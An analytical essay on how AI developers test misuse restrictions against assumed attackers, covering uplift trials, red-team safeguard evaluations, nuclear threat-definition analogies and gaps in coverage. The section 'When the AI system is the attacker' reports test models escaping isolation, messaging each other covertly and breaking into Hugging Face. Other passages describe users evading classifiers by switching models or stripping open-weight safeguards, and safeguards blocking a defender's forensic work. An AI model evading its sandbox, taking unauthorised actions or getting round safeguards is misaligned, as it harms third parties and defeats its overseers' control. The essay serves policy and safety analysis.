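Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. Help Net Security reports that in early testing it had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1, with about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and 40% fewer in biology. If Fable 5.1 blocked biology questions about as often as Fable 5 did after the August revision, roughly nine of every 100 biology fallbacks from the June launch would remain. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, which would mean the classifier has improved and not just become more lenient.

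The remaining limits mostly affect professionals. Fable 5.2 still blocks requests for penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit writing and most biology research. Opus 4.8 answers the blocked cyber requests, and Opus 5 answers the biology ones. As recently as September, IntuitionLabs described the Life Sciences Verification Program as open by invitation only.

OpenAI's worked examples date from May, four months before it released GPT-6 Astra, a model that met the company's Critical threshold for cyber abilities. The examples show how OpenAI grades access, but it may set the limits differently for GPT-6.2, its current flagship. As models get stronger, OpenAI has more reason to verify users strictly, and defenders have more reason to want access.

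Anthropic also lets customers on its enterprise plan use Mythos 5.2 through Claude Security without individual vetting, even if they are not in the Cyber Verification Program. Claude Security scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks whether they have been fixed. Customers get the stronger model's help with this defensive task, and Anthropic does not have to decide whether to trust them with the model's other capabilities.

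## Testing a restriction against the threat it assumes

A restriction on an AI system can turn out to be useless in three ways. The model may lack the dangerous ability, so that the restriction only gets in the way of honest users. The safeguards may fail to stop the people in the threat profile. Or the developer may have had the wrong people in mind. Testing a restriction therefore means answering three questions:

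- Does the model have the ability?
- Does the restriction hold against the assumed actor?
- Is that the right actor to assume?

Suppose a town fits a childproof latch to its swimming pool gate, but the people most likely to drown are teenagers who climb the fence at night. The town can measure whether the water is deep enough to drown in and ask some four-year-olds to try the latch, but neither test would show who is most at risk.

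### Whether the model has the ability

Nobody can ethically find out whether a model helps people build a biological weapon by having them build one. Developers use proxy tasks instead, which are safer tasks chosen because success at them should go together with success at the dangerous one. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind reasons from such tasks:

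1. Describe plausible ways in which someone could cause severe harm with the model.
2. Set a capability threshold for that harm.
3. Choose proxy tasks that correlate closely with the abilities the harm requires.
4. Test the model on them, making a real effort to draw out its best performance.
5. If it does badly, conclude that it lacks the ability and needs no special safeguards against that misuse.

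Shah and colleagues call the result an inability safety case. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The threshold in step two of an inability case still depends on the assumed attacker, even though a model that cannot do something cannot do it for anyone.

The argument is only as good as the link between the proxy and the real task. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which applies the same reasoning to cyberattacks, asks developers to justify their choice of hacking puzzles. They can show that the puzzles require similar steps to a real attack, or that puzzle scores predict success in one. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that proxy results do not always reliably predict what happens when people make decisions in real situations. As a minimum standard, it suggests that before drawing conclusions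 about a distant task, researchers should show that a proxy predicts performance on similar tasks, for example by explaining more than 25% of the variation in new data. A proxy that meets this standard could still leave most of the variation unexplained.

Inability is also harder to show than ability. One success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure may mean that the testers prompted it poorly or that the model did not reveal what it could do. *Safety Cases* (2024) therefore recommends training the model further on the proxy tasks and arguing that it is safe because of inability only if it still fails, preferably by a comfortable margin.

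The strongest models no longer fail biology tests, so their developers can seldom rule out danger by pointing to low scores. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tested AI agents on designing DNA fragments, getting DNA orders past suppliers' screening, and programming a laboratory robot. Leading models matched or exceeded human experts. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative, although a group of harder tasks still distinguishes between models.

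A high benchmark score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either. The benchmark measures the model alone, but the threat profile describes a person using the model, and that person may ask the wrong question or believe a wrong answer.

### Trials with beginners

Researchers measure uplift directly by giving some people an AI system and others only the internet, then comparing how well they do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest such trial in a laboratory. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people in the Boston area who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Most were undergraduates. It randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI.

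Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks: measuring liquids accurately, growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a type of virus used in gene therapy, and measuring RNA. The middle three form the core of a method for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what the models could contribute, not how well a restriction worked.

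Four people with AI finished the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The AI group did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the other group, although chance could explain this difference. The AI group also got further on average, and a larger share of its participants reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

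So few people finished that the main comparison could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is decent evidence against a very large effect from mid-2025 models but weak evidence against a moderate one.

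A trial of computer-based tasks gave a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments problems from eight benchmarks, some of which allowed up to 13 hours. AI raised the share of correct answers from about 5% to just over 17%, a little more than threefold. The paper describes people with AI as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. On a test of virology troubleshooting, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts without AI scored 22.2%.

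The design was looser than the laboratory trial's. Ten participants without a science or engineering background alternated between working with and without AI, in a fixed order. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and typically did one coding task each. On one virology problem AI made no clear difference, perhaps because everyone had received the key scientific paper at the start. If so, AI helps novices partly by helping them find the right document. Errors in the instructions and refusals by some models make this result less certain.

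In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed the laboratory trial's chat transcripts and notebooks and found that the models had given bad advice, so the trial does not establish that AI helps with thinking but not with manual work. For the DNA assembly task, 60 people in the AI group requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as choosing correctly, but many had ordered a mix of right and wrong fragments. In their last attempt, 27 used the wrong fragments and another four used the wrong method. Of the 29 whose plan could have worked, 12 (41%) succeeded. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, so a repeat of the trial might find a larger effect.

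Developers sometimes run much smaller trials before a release. Reflection, an AI company, had novices use either its new model, Beam, or an existing model, Kimi K3, to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus, and scored the plans on 14 points. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) acknowledges that the sample was small, that one result was an outlier and that the difference was not statistically significant, yet concludes that neither model gives novices material uplift. A small trial without a significant result can't support that conclusion. Comparing two models also shows little about how much either adds to an internet search.

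The table shows which assumed actor each trial can inform a developer about.

| Trial | What participants did | Main result | Actor it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Hands-on laboratory work for eight weeks | 5.2% finished the core tasks with AI, 6.6% without | A beginner who already has a laboratory and materials but nobody to ask |
| Zhang and colleagues | Written and coding problems | About 17% correct with AI, 5% without | A beginner who lacks knowledge or needs help with design on a computer |
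| *Beam Model Technical Report* | A written plan | No significant difference between two models | A beginner choosing between those two models |

None of these trials represents a team of experts or a state programme, and they only partly represent the science graduate in Anthropic's threshold. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review, suggests that people with basic university training in biology may gain more from AI than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Half of the participants in the laboratory trial came from biological subjects, but 84% of all participants scored 10 or less out of 30 for biology experience.

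One of the trial's leaders, writing for METR (2026), says the trial directly tested only one threat model and that trials with experts would be much harder to run. Expert teams are difficult to recruit, success at original research is difficult to define, and the work needs closer oversight. Time is another obstacle, since companies released four new leading models while the laboratory trial was running. That trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to organise.

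METR's post proposes running large trials about every six months and using them to check the benchmarks that developers rely on in between. The trials would reveal some dangers only after release, so the proposal covers only models whose safeguards the developer can still tighten.

Even a large effect in the laboratory would not mean an equally large increase in risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful, forecasters would associate that result with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. But Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, caution against taking comfort from beginners' inexperience, because they think the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic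 laboratory skills.

### Whether the safeguards hold

Once a model has a dangerous ability, the developer has to show that its safeguards stop the assumed actor from using that ability. In the trial by Zhang and colleagues, the models had their ordinary safeguards, and 89.6% of the participants with AI showed no sign of trouble getting past them. This gives some reason to doubt that such safeguards would stop the assumed actor, but the participants were answering test questions, not trying to plan an attack from start to finish.

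The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* recommends five steps for testing safeguards against misuse:

1. State what the safeguards must achieve, preferably including which threat actors they must stop and what the developer assumes about them.
2. List the safeguards. Some keep people from getting harmful help, some keep people from reaching the system at all, and some keep the other safeguards working over time.
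3. Gather evidence that they work, for example by paying a red team, a group of testers who try to get past them. Outsiders should collect some of the evidence or check it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, because people keep finding new jailbreaks.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are good enough, and share the reasoning with outsiders who can criticise it.

The first step largely determines what the other steps mean. A red team can test the requirement that safeguards stop a person with no training from getting working attack code within a month, but it could never confirm the requirement that they prevent cyberattacks.

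Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, work through these steps for an imaginary developer. They assume a novice with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000, who spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one particular route. The developer has to show that its model, with safeguards, adds less than a chosen amount of expected harm.

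First, specialists write a set of harmful requests that the assumed attacker would need answered. A red team then tries to get the answers, and the developer records how many requests each member gets answered and how long it takes. To keep the results consistent, the developer adds the delay a ban would have caused to a tester's time instead of banning the account. A separate team estimates that delay by trying to open new accounts.

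The developer then estimates whether the delay is long enough to matter. Clymer and colleagues calculate the yearly risk as

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts a year, D is the damage from a successful one, p(t) is the chance that someone who spends time t succeeds, and f(t) describes how long people are willing to keep trying. The integral is the average chance of success over everyone who tries. Safeguards enter the formula through p(t). If an attacker makes Q requests a week, getting r answers takes r/Q weeks from an unguarded model. From a guarded one it takes r/Q + E(r) weeks, where E(r) is the extra time that the red team needed. The attacker reaches the same chance of success, but later, and many people will have given up by then.

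Suppose, using invented numbers, that 50 people a year attempt an attack. Half give up after 10 weeks and the other half after 30. Suppose also that the safeguards add 20 weeks to an attacker's work, so 30 weeks with the guarded model achieves what 10 weeks would with the unguarded one.

| Situation | Success within 10 weeks | Success within 30 weeks | Expected successes a year |
|---|---|---|---|
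| No AI system | 0% | 1% | 0.25 |
| Model without safeguards | 2% | 10% | 3 |
| Model with safeguards | 0% | 2% | 0.5 |

The model adds 2.75 successful attacks a year without safeguards and 0.25 with them. The developer multiplies that figure by the damage per attack and compares the result with its limit. Twenty weeks would hardly hinder an organisation prepared to spend three years on the project. A red team's results therefore can't show that safeguards are adequate until somebody specifies how patient the attacker is.

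Clymer and colleagues also plan for safeguards that fail after release. The red team keeps working while the model is in use, and the developer promises to fix any serious weakness within a month, by withdrawing access if necessary. In one of their simulations, someone publishes a jailbreak that defeats every safeguard, and the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because novices need time to use what they learn. The plan would not work for harms that need only a few answers or a few days.

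The red team must also be at least as capable as the attacker it stands in for. In the example, its members are more skilled than the average novice, earn large sums for getting past the safeguards and own no shares in the company. Shah and colleagues would give testers further advantages, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, to make up for the greater effort a real attacker might put in.

Clymer and colleagues describe their calculation as a toy model with very uncertain inputs, but think it is generally better than no model. They also warn that a developer who makes every assumption pessimistic may raise false alarms and burden itself unnecessarily. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents the method as one option among several. A developer could instead argue that its AI model cannot cause the harm, or work on making society better able to withstand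 it.

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report by the testing organisation FAR.AI, found that safeguards vary greatly by company and by area of risk. Results for one company's safeguards therefore reveal little about another's.

The case in the example depends on the assumption that the model can add serious risk only by helping novices along the one chosen route. This is the most important assumption, but it has the weakest support. It rests on an expert assessment of the model's test results. If the experts overlooked a second route or a better-funded attacker, the conclusion would be wrong even if every later step were correct.

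### Whether it is the right attacker

Nuclear regulators face the same problem and don't let each plant choose which attacker to prepare for. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sets a design basis threat, the official description of the attacker that a site must be able to defeat. According to *Nuclear Power*, testimony from Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, the description covers the number of attackers and their training, weapons and tactics. The NRC then tests plants with mock attacks, known as force-on-force inspections. Because the NRC has described the attacker in advance, a plant's operator can't excuse a defeat by saying that it never expected so many people or such weapons.

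Under a US rule from 1967, a plant's owner need not design it to withstand attacks by an enemy of the United States, "whether a foreign government or other person". The reasoning is that defending the country is the government's job, and that a power company can't be expected to fight off an army. The rule does not imply that such an attack is unlikely. It is debatable whether the rule covers some attackers, such as a terrorist group that a foreign government supports.

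An AI developer that leaves state programmes out of its thresholds can make a similar case, since no company can match a state's resources. But the nuclear rule relies on armed forces to guard against the attackers that the plant may ignore. No comparable rule makes a government agency responsible for the attackers that an AI developer leaves out.

The NRC strengthened its design basis threat in April 2003, in response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, and required plants to defend against a larger threat. According to GAO, the process was generally logical and well defined. Trained staff based their recommendations on what terrorists had already shown they could do.

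However, the staff also asked for the industry's views before the commissioners decided. The industry objected to some proposals, including certain weapons that attackers might carry, and the staff changed some of their recommendations. NRC officials attributed the changes to further analysis of intelligence, but GAO's *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) concluded that the process made the threat appear to be based on what the industry thought it could feasibly defend against. GAO did not prove that the industry had weakened the standard, but the way the NRC collected comments made that hard to rule out. Danielle Brian, who headed the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, went further and told Congress that the report described inappropriate influence.

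Another case supports the suspicion. POGO's *GAO Report* concerns two facilities that make fuel for the US Navy and may together store 50 metric tons of highly enriched uranium. The NRC defined the threat that these sites had to prepare for, while the Department of Energy defined it for nuclear weapons sites with the same kind of material. POGO said the fuel facilities were preparing for about half as many attackers as the weapons sites were, with less lethal weapons. A terrorist who wanted the uranium would have little reason to bring fewer people to one kind of site than the other, so at least one of the two definitions probably reflected something besides the threat.

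Regulators should consider the industry's views, since demanding the impossible of private guards will not make a plant safer. But what attackers can do is a separate question from what a company can afford to stop. Answering the two separately lets everyone see the gap between them and discuss who should fill it. A regulator that instead describes a weaker attacker, one the company can handle, leaves that gap out of the record.

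### What AI testing lacks by comparison

AI has no official equivalent of the design basis threat. Each developer writes its own threat profile, even though it has a stake in the result. The NRC had staff whose job was to assess the threat, and it consulted the industry only afterwards. GAO had access to the full details, which the public never saw, and could compare the staff's recommendations with the final version. When an AI company changes its assumed attacker, outsiders can usually compare only the published versions, without seeing the drafts or objections behind the change.

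AI testing also lacks anything like a complete mock attack. An inspection at a nuclear plant tests the guards, barriers and response together, against people who play the attackers the regulator has described. Each AI test covers only part of an attack. The laboratory trial used real equipment, but the models had no safety classifiers, and Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials. Red teams face the real safeguards but stop once they have the text of an answer. A closer equivalent would give novices a guarded model and a budget of $30,000, and ask them to find their own materials and produce a harmless virus. This would be slow and expensive, but it would test the ability and the restriction together against the actor Clymer and colleagues assume.

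A mock attack can't show whether the regulator has described the right attacker. According to the Congressional Research Service (2006), the NRC was then proposing to expand its rule to cover attackers who arrive by water and attackers who combine a vehicle bomb with another assault. A plant could have passed every inspection based on the earlier rule without showing that it could stop attackers arriving by water. Similarly, if an AI developer's red team only plays a novice, the model may pass every test without anyone checking how much it would help a funded team of biologists.

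## When the threat lies outside the profile

A restriction can pass every test against the attacker its developer had in mind and still leave most of the danger. Suppose a restriction prevents 90% of the harm within its scope. If that scope covers 80% of all the harm people could do with the model, the restriction prevents 72% of the total (0.9 × 0.8). If the scope covers only 30%, the same restriction prevents 27%.

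Coverage can drop because attackers switch to something the limit doesn't cover, or because a new danger appears alongside the old one. The table starts from a total harm of 100.

| What happens | Harm inside the scope | Harm outside the scope | Harm removed | Share of total removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The profile fits | 80 | 20 | 72 | 72% |
| Attackers move outside the scope | 30 | 70 | 27 | 27% |
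| New harm appears outside the scope | 80 | 187 | 72 | 27% |

If attackers have moved outside the profile, the limit has lost more than half its value but burdens honest users as much as before, so the developer should ask whether to keep it. If new harm has appeared outside the profile, the limit still prevents as much harm as before, but the developer also needs another measure. In either case, making the limit more effective within its scope helps little. When the limit covers 30% of all harm, raising its effectiveness from 90% to 99% increases the share of harm it prevents from 27% to about 30%. Widening its scope to half of all harm, at 90% effectiveness, would increase that share to 45%.

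Nobody has measured coverage for a real model. In many cases nobody could, because developers routinely leave their assumptions about attackers unstated or vague, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026). The evidence comes from individual cases, which can show that a threat lies outside a scope but not how much of the total harm it accounts for.

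### Working scientists instead of novices

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is the fullest public account of who seeks dangerous help from a commercial model. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including five cases in biology. Anthropic designed the safeguards on its older models mainly to keep novices from recreating known biological weapons, but the people in these five cases were working scientists, and in four cases the work had links to a state. Anthropic withholds their names and does not assert that they intended harm.

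In May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The application proposed that a military research institute study changes to the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus that affect how well it spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic investigated and found that dozens of life scientists in countries it doesn't serve were using its models through a platform. The platform's developer had arranged for a competitor's model to handle requests that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days.

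Another researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Because the classifiers on stronger models blocked such work, the researcher used two of Anthropic's weakest models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic estimates that these models mostly gave clerical help with data analysis and study design.

Two other researchers used Claude to study and redesign toxins, and the classifier let most of this through. Anthropic says this was by design, because new toxins that might become painkillers or poisons lay outside the classifier's scope.

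Whether the classifier blocked a request therefore depended more on the task than on the person. It blocked experts who asked for things on its list, even though the list was written with novices in mind, and it missed experts who asked for something else. Anthropic now believes it can safely offer the most advanced biological abilities only through programmes for trusted users. The company had already tightened the limits on Fable 5, and none of the biology cases involved that model.

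In computer security, the attacker's skill has become a poor basis for a profile. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, and concluded that technical skill no longer separates high-risk actors from low-risk ones, who now differ in how well they orchestrate AI systems. The September report describes a politically motivated hacker, several criminals and a state espionage operator who each attacked many victims. A year earlier, such campaigns would have required many skilled people. A profile that sorts attackers by training would put these actors in separate categories, although AI has made their abilities much more alike.

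Anthropic chose the most notable and novel activity it had found, so the cases largely leave out ordinary misuse and don't show that novices have stopped being a danger. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article on how AI models respond to requests from terrorists, reports that the organisation Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave operational help, with links to more than 70 deaths. That count doesn't establish that the attacks would have failed without AI. But the article mainly concerns people who radicalise themselves online, who are much closer to the novice in the older profile than a virologist is.

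Not every scientist at a state institute is a threat. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. It treats the cases as evidence that such institutions use its models for dual-use work, but says explicitly that they are not evidence of an imminent attack.

The restriction also had some value against people it wasn't designed for. It pushed the bird flu researcher onto weaker models, and the blocked grant application alerted Anthropic to a platform it had not known about. A block can alert the developer even when the person who triggers it can switch to another model, but only if the developer keeps enough data to investigate and runs the model on its own servers.

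RAND (2026) recommends different defences for different actors. Cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual with few resources. A state programme or a well-funded group can work around these barriers, so RAND focuses more on raising the cost of an attack and the odds of getting caught. Steph Guerra, who led the study, said in a RAND interview that model safeguards alone would not slow down a sophisticated state with a biological weapons programme. If Guerra is right, adding states to a developer's threat profile would have limited use unless governments also worked on detecting and attributing attacks.

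### Missiles, drones and surveillance

The September report also describes six cases of work on conventional weapons or the intelligence and procurement behind them: three in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen. A model could become very good at writing rocket guidance software without crossing a threshold for biological weapons or cyberattacks.

The group in Yemen was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 km, and a set of missiles that included a hypersonic version. It used Claude in place of human software engineers, with separate copies of the model writing code, doing research and reviewing the results. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working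 weapon. The company does not name the group, but The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* says the context clearly points to the Houthi militia.

In one of the Russian cases, freelancers developed software for a swarm of attack drones that could select targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. They tested it in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards.

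The harm can also be political. A consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance platform for the state intelligence service. The platform covered about 25 million SIM cards and targeted the country's own citizens. This case falls outside a typical threat profile, which treats the government as a victim or an ally.

Anthropic also tested how useful its models would be for such work. In *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), models wrote software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle. Code from Opus 5 hit a parked, brightly coloured vehicle on 80% of launches, compared with 70% for Mythos Preview and 15% for Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model. Across all nine settings, Opus 5 succeeded on only 20% of launches, and no model could consistently hit a camouflaged or evading vehicle.

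Opus 5 did better than the Mythos models on every drone task, yet Anthropic uses it as the safer substitute when Fable 5 receives a restricted biology question. A developer therefore cannot assume that one ranking of its models by danger holds for every harm.

Other companies' safeguards have similar gaps. For *Guardrails Under Test*, Tech Against Terrorism graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The models refused about 80% of requests about explosives, but complied with roughly two-thirds of those about operational security, task planning by AI agents, and autonomous operations. The article concludes that the guardrails seem to have been built "around the questions developers expected to be asked". Each test was a single question with no follow-up, so a persistent user might get more help than these figures suggest.

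Developers can reasonably defend their focus on biology and computer security. A pandemic could kill far more people than a rocket, and a company with limited staff should start with the worst outcomes. Software is also only one part of a weapon. The people in the weapons development cases already had relevant expertise and access to hardware, and Anthropic expects materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint for now. Anthropic ran its drone tests entirely in simulation. A broad limit would also hinder civilian drone work, because much of the software that steers a military drone also steers a civilian one. The group in Yemen had adapted an open-source autopilot.

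Developers can also extend a limit once they discover a new harm. Anthropic's usage policy already prohibited weapons design, and the company has since added classifiers for weapons development and high-yield explosives. But extending a limit doesn't disable software that people have already built and can run without the model. By the time of the ban, the group in Yemen had built simulation tools that run without Claude. The Malian platform runs on local models, so banning the consultant interrupted further design work but left the surveillance system running.

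### Systems built around weaker models

When the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, it treated the dangerous ability as contained in those two models. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) argue that the ability belongs to the whole system: the model, the software around it, and how people use and test it. They consider limits on a model necessary but not sufficient.

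Their main experiment used a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a home computer. They planted nine weaknesses in a program and asked the system to find them. With hand-written components around the model, including pattern detection and a collection of attack examples, the system found all nine. Without those components, the model found none that a crash could confirm, though it identified the right line of code for two.

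This is good evidence that a test score may be due to the software around a model rather than the model itself. It is weaker evidence that small models are dangerous, because the hand-written components were responsible for nearly all of the score, and whoever wrote them already knew a lot about software flaws. Riegler and colleagues also tested only one target with planted flaws.

They cite a larger project, AgentFlow, that used a much stronger open-weight model. AgentFlow automatically improves the software around a model, and it found ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser, all of which the vendor confirmed. The project needed 192 specialised processors for a week, which a lone beginner is unlikely to have. A threat profile could account for such systems by stating the attacker's software and computing power as well as the model.

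Tests can also exaggerate a danger. Riegler and colleagues made 225 attempts to get harmful answers from each of two older models. An automated judge rated 40% of the attempts on Claude Sonnet 4 as successful, but a manual check found no usable harmful content in any of them. For GPT-4o, the judge rated 60.9% as successful, and the manual check found usable harmful content in 45.8%. The exact rates are uncertain because one person did the manual check and judged each answer once. However, three automated graders using a stricter standard also rated GPT-4o as much more harmful than Claude Sonnet 4. A government that relied on scores like the first judge's could withdraw a model over answers that contain no usable harmful content.

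Riegler and colleagues want to require whoever builds the software around the model to assess such systems. European law assigns duties to providers, deployers, importers and distributors, and none of these roles clearly fits that person. The proposal would help with companies that sell AI tools, but a criminal who assembles a system privately won't submit an assessment.

Guerra's team at RAND tested several open-weight models and found their abilities quite comparable to those of leading models. Guerra said that removing the open-weight models' safeguards was "pretty trivial and low-cost" and within reach of many capable actors.

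Most developers of leading open-weight models do not report testing for such tampering, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of the paper's standards for evaluation practice, and most met none.

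An open-weight model reduces the value of restricting a hosted one only to the extent that it can replace it, and it is often less capable. *Guardrails Under Test* cites a joint British and American government evaluation that used a simulated attack with 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American systems reached step 28.5. An attacker who had to use Kimi K3 would therefore be considerably less capable.

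That advantage is temporary. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the leading closed ones by six months to a year. In *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026), the RAND economist Sytsma models how, as the cost of reproducing an ability falls, more actors find it worth acquiring and the burden of enforcement grows even if the policy stays the same. Export controls and similar measures therefore provide only limited time. Sytsma argues that governments should use it to protect the later steps between an AI ability and harm, because the physical or other inputs an attacker needs for those steps may stay scarce after the models have become common.

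Guerra points out that in biology, an attacker who gets information from a model still has to obtain materials, make and test the agent, turn it into a weapon and release it.

Several defences can be better than one strong one. Suppose three independent defences each stop half of the attacks that reach them. Together they stop 87.5%. If an attacker avoids one of them by switching to an open-weight model, the other two still stop 75%. A developer that relied only on a limit that normally stops 90% of attacks would stop none of that attacker's attempts.

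The advantage depends on the defences having different weaknesses. Three measures designed to stop novices might all fail against the same expert. RAND's strategy combines nine measures of several kinds to avoid this. Three restrict access to dangerous information and AI tools, and one extends the screening of biological materials and the customers who order them. Three are meant to deter attackers through early warning, attribution and a rapid response to outbreaks, and the last two are for detecting misuse and sharing warnings.

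Some of these measures will take years to build, and several lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Individual layers can also be weaker than they look. In *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) found that limits inside specialised biology software were ineffective at stopping current AI agents from using it for harm. The strategy also has its own threat profile. According to RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), it concentrates on events at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic, so it may not be the best plan against a small poisoning.

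### When the AI system is the attacker

In July 2026, some of OpenAI's AI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without any human telling them to. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills on a set of very difficult puzzles.

OpenAI (2026) made the models less likely to refuse cyber requests and left out the classifiers it uses with its public products, because it wanted to measure the models' maximum ability. Restrictions may therefore be absent while a developer is still testing whether a model needs them.

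OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models were supposed to be isolated from the internet and, in this test, from each other. Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Copies of it found a way to exchange messages and reach the internet, then looked for the puzzles' solutions on other companies' systems. Between 11 and 12 July they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained some private data.

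The difficulty of the test contributed to the incident. The test had 898 puzzles, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the puzzles the models discussed in their messages during the incident. The models rarely gave up, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked.

A threat profile written for misuse does not cover this attacker. The people running the test were authorised staff with a legitimate purpose, so vetting them more carefully would have made no difference. The models' goal, solving a puzzle, was also harmless on its face, and the harm came from how they pursued it.

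Still, OpenAI and its main competitors already had thresholds for models that evade human control. The incident is therefore better evidence that developers applied their safeguards too narrowly than that they failed to foresee the general danger.

OpenAI replies that the missing safeguards would have helped. In a later evaluation, the models' tendency to attack surrounding computer systems fell by a factor of more than 100 in some cases when OpenAI used the instructions and software of its public ChatGPT service. The company also calculates that its current monitoring, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

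These figures are encouraging, but OpenAI produced them with hindsight, after improving its monitoring specifically to recognise the behaviour in this incident. A different kind of misbehaviour might be harder to spot. An alert also helps only if someone understands it. One OpenAI team had noticed the unauthorised messages and internet access in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem in early July did not know how significant that activity was.

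OpenAI now requires such monitoring for training and tests that give tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These measures apply to the model's actions regardless of who started the task.

### A limit that stopped the defender

Hugging Face detected the intrusion without knowing who was behind it. The attackers had left a log of more than 17,000 events, and the company wanted AI to help work out what they had done. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it first tried leading models from commercial providers. The analysis required submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* names Claude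 Opus and Fable among the models that blocked them.

Anthropic classifies analysing system logs as benign. But these logs were full of material that also appears in an attack, and the safeguards could not distinguish the company investigating a break-in from someone carrying one out.

Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of the days the company would normally have expected. It reconstructed the order of events, identified the stolen credentials and separated real damage from decoys.

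The restrictions therefore applied in full only to the company under attack, since OpenAI had relaxed them for the models that attacked it. In the opening illustration, a limit could at worst remove no harm, but a limit that also hampers defenders can add harm. Suppose slower defence increases the harm outside the scope by 10%. At 80% coverage, the limit would remove 72 units of harm and add 2. At 30% coverage, it would remove 27 and add 7, so poor coverage reduces the benefit and increases the damage.

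Hugging Face does not regard its experience as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. It advises other defenders to choose and check a capable model that they can run themselves before they need it. Doing so also keeps data about the attack, including any passwords, on their own systems. But a small company may lack the computers or staff to run such a model.

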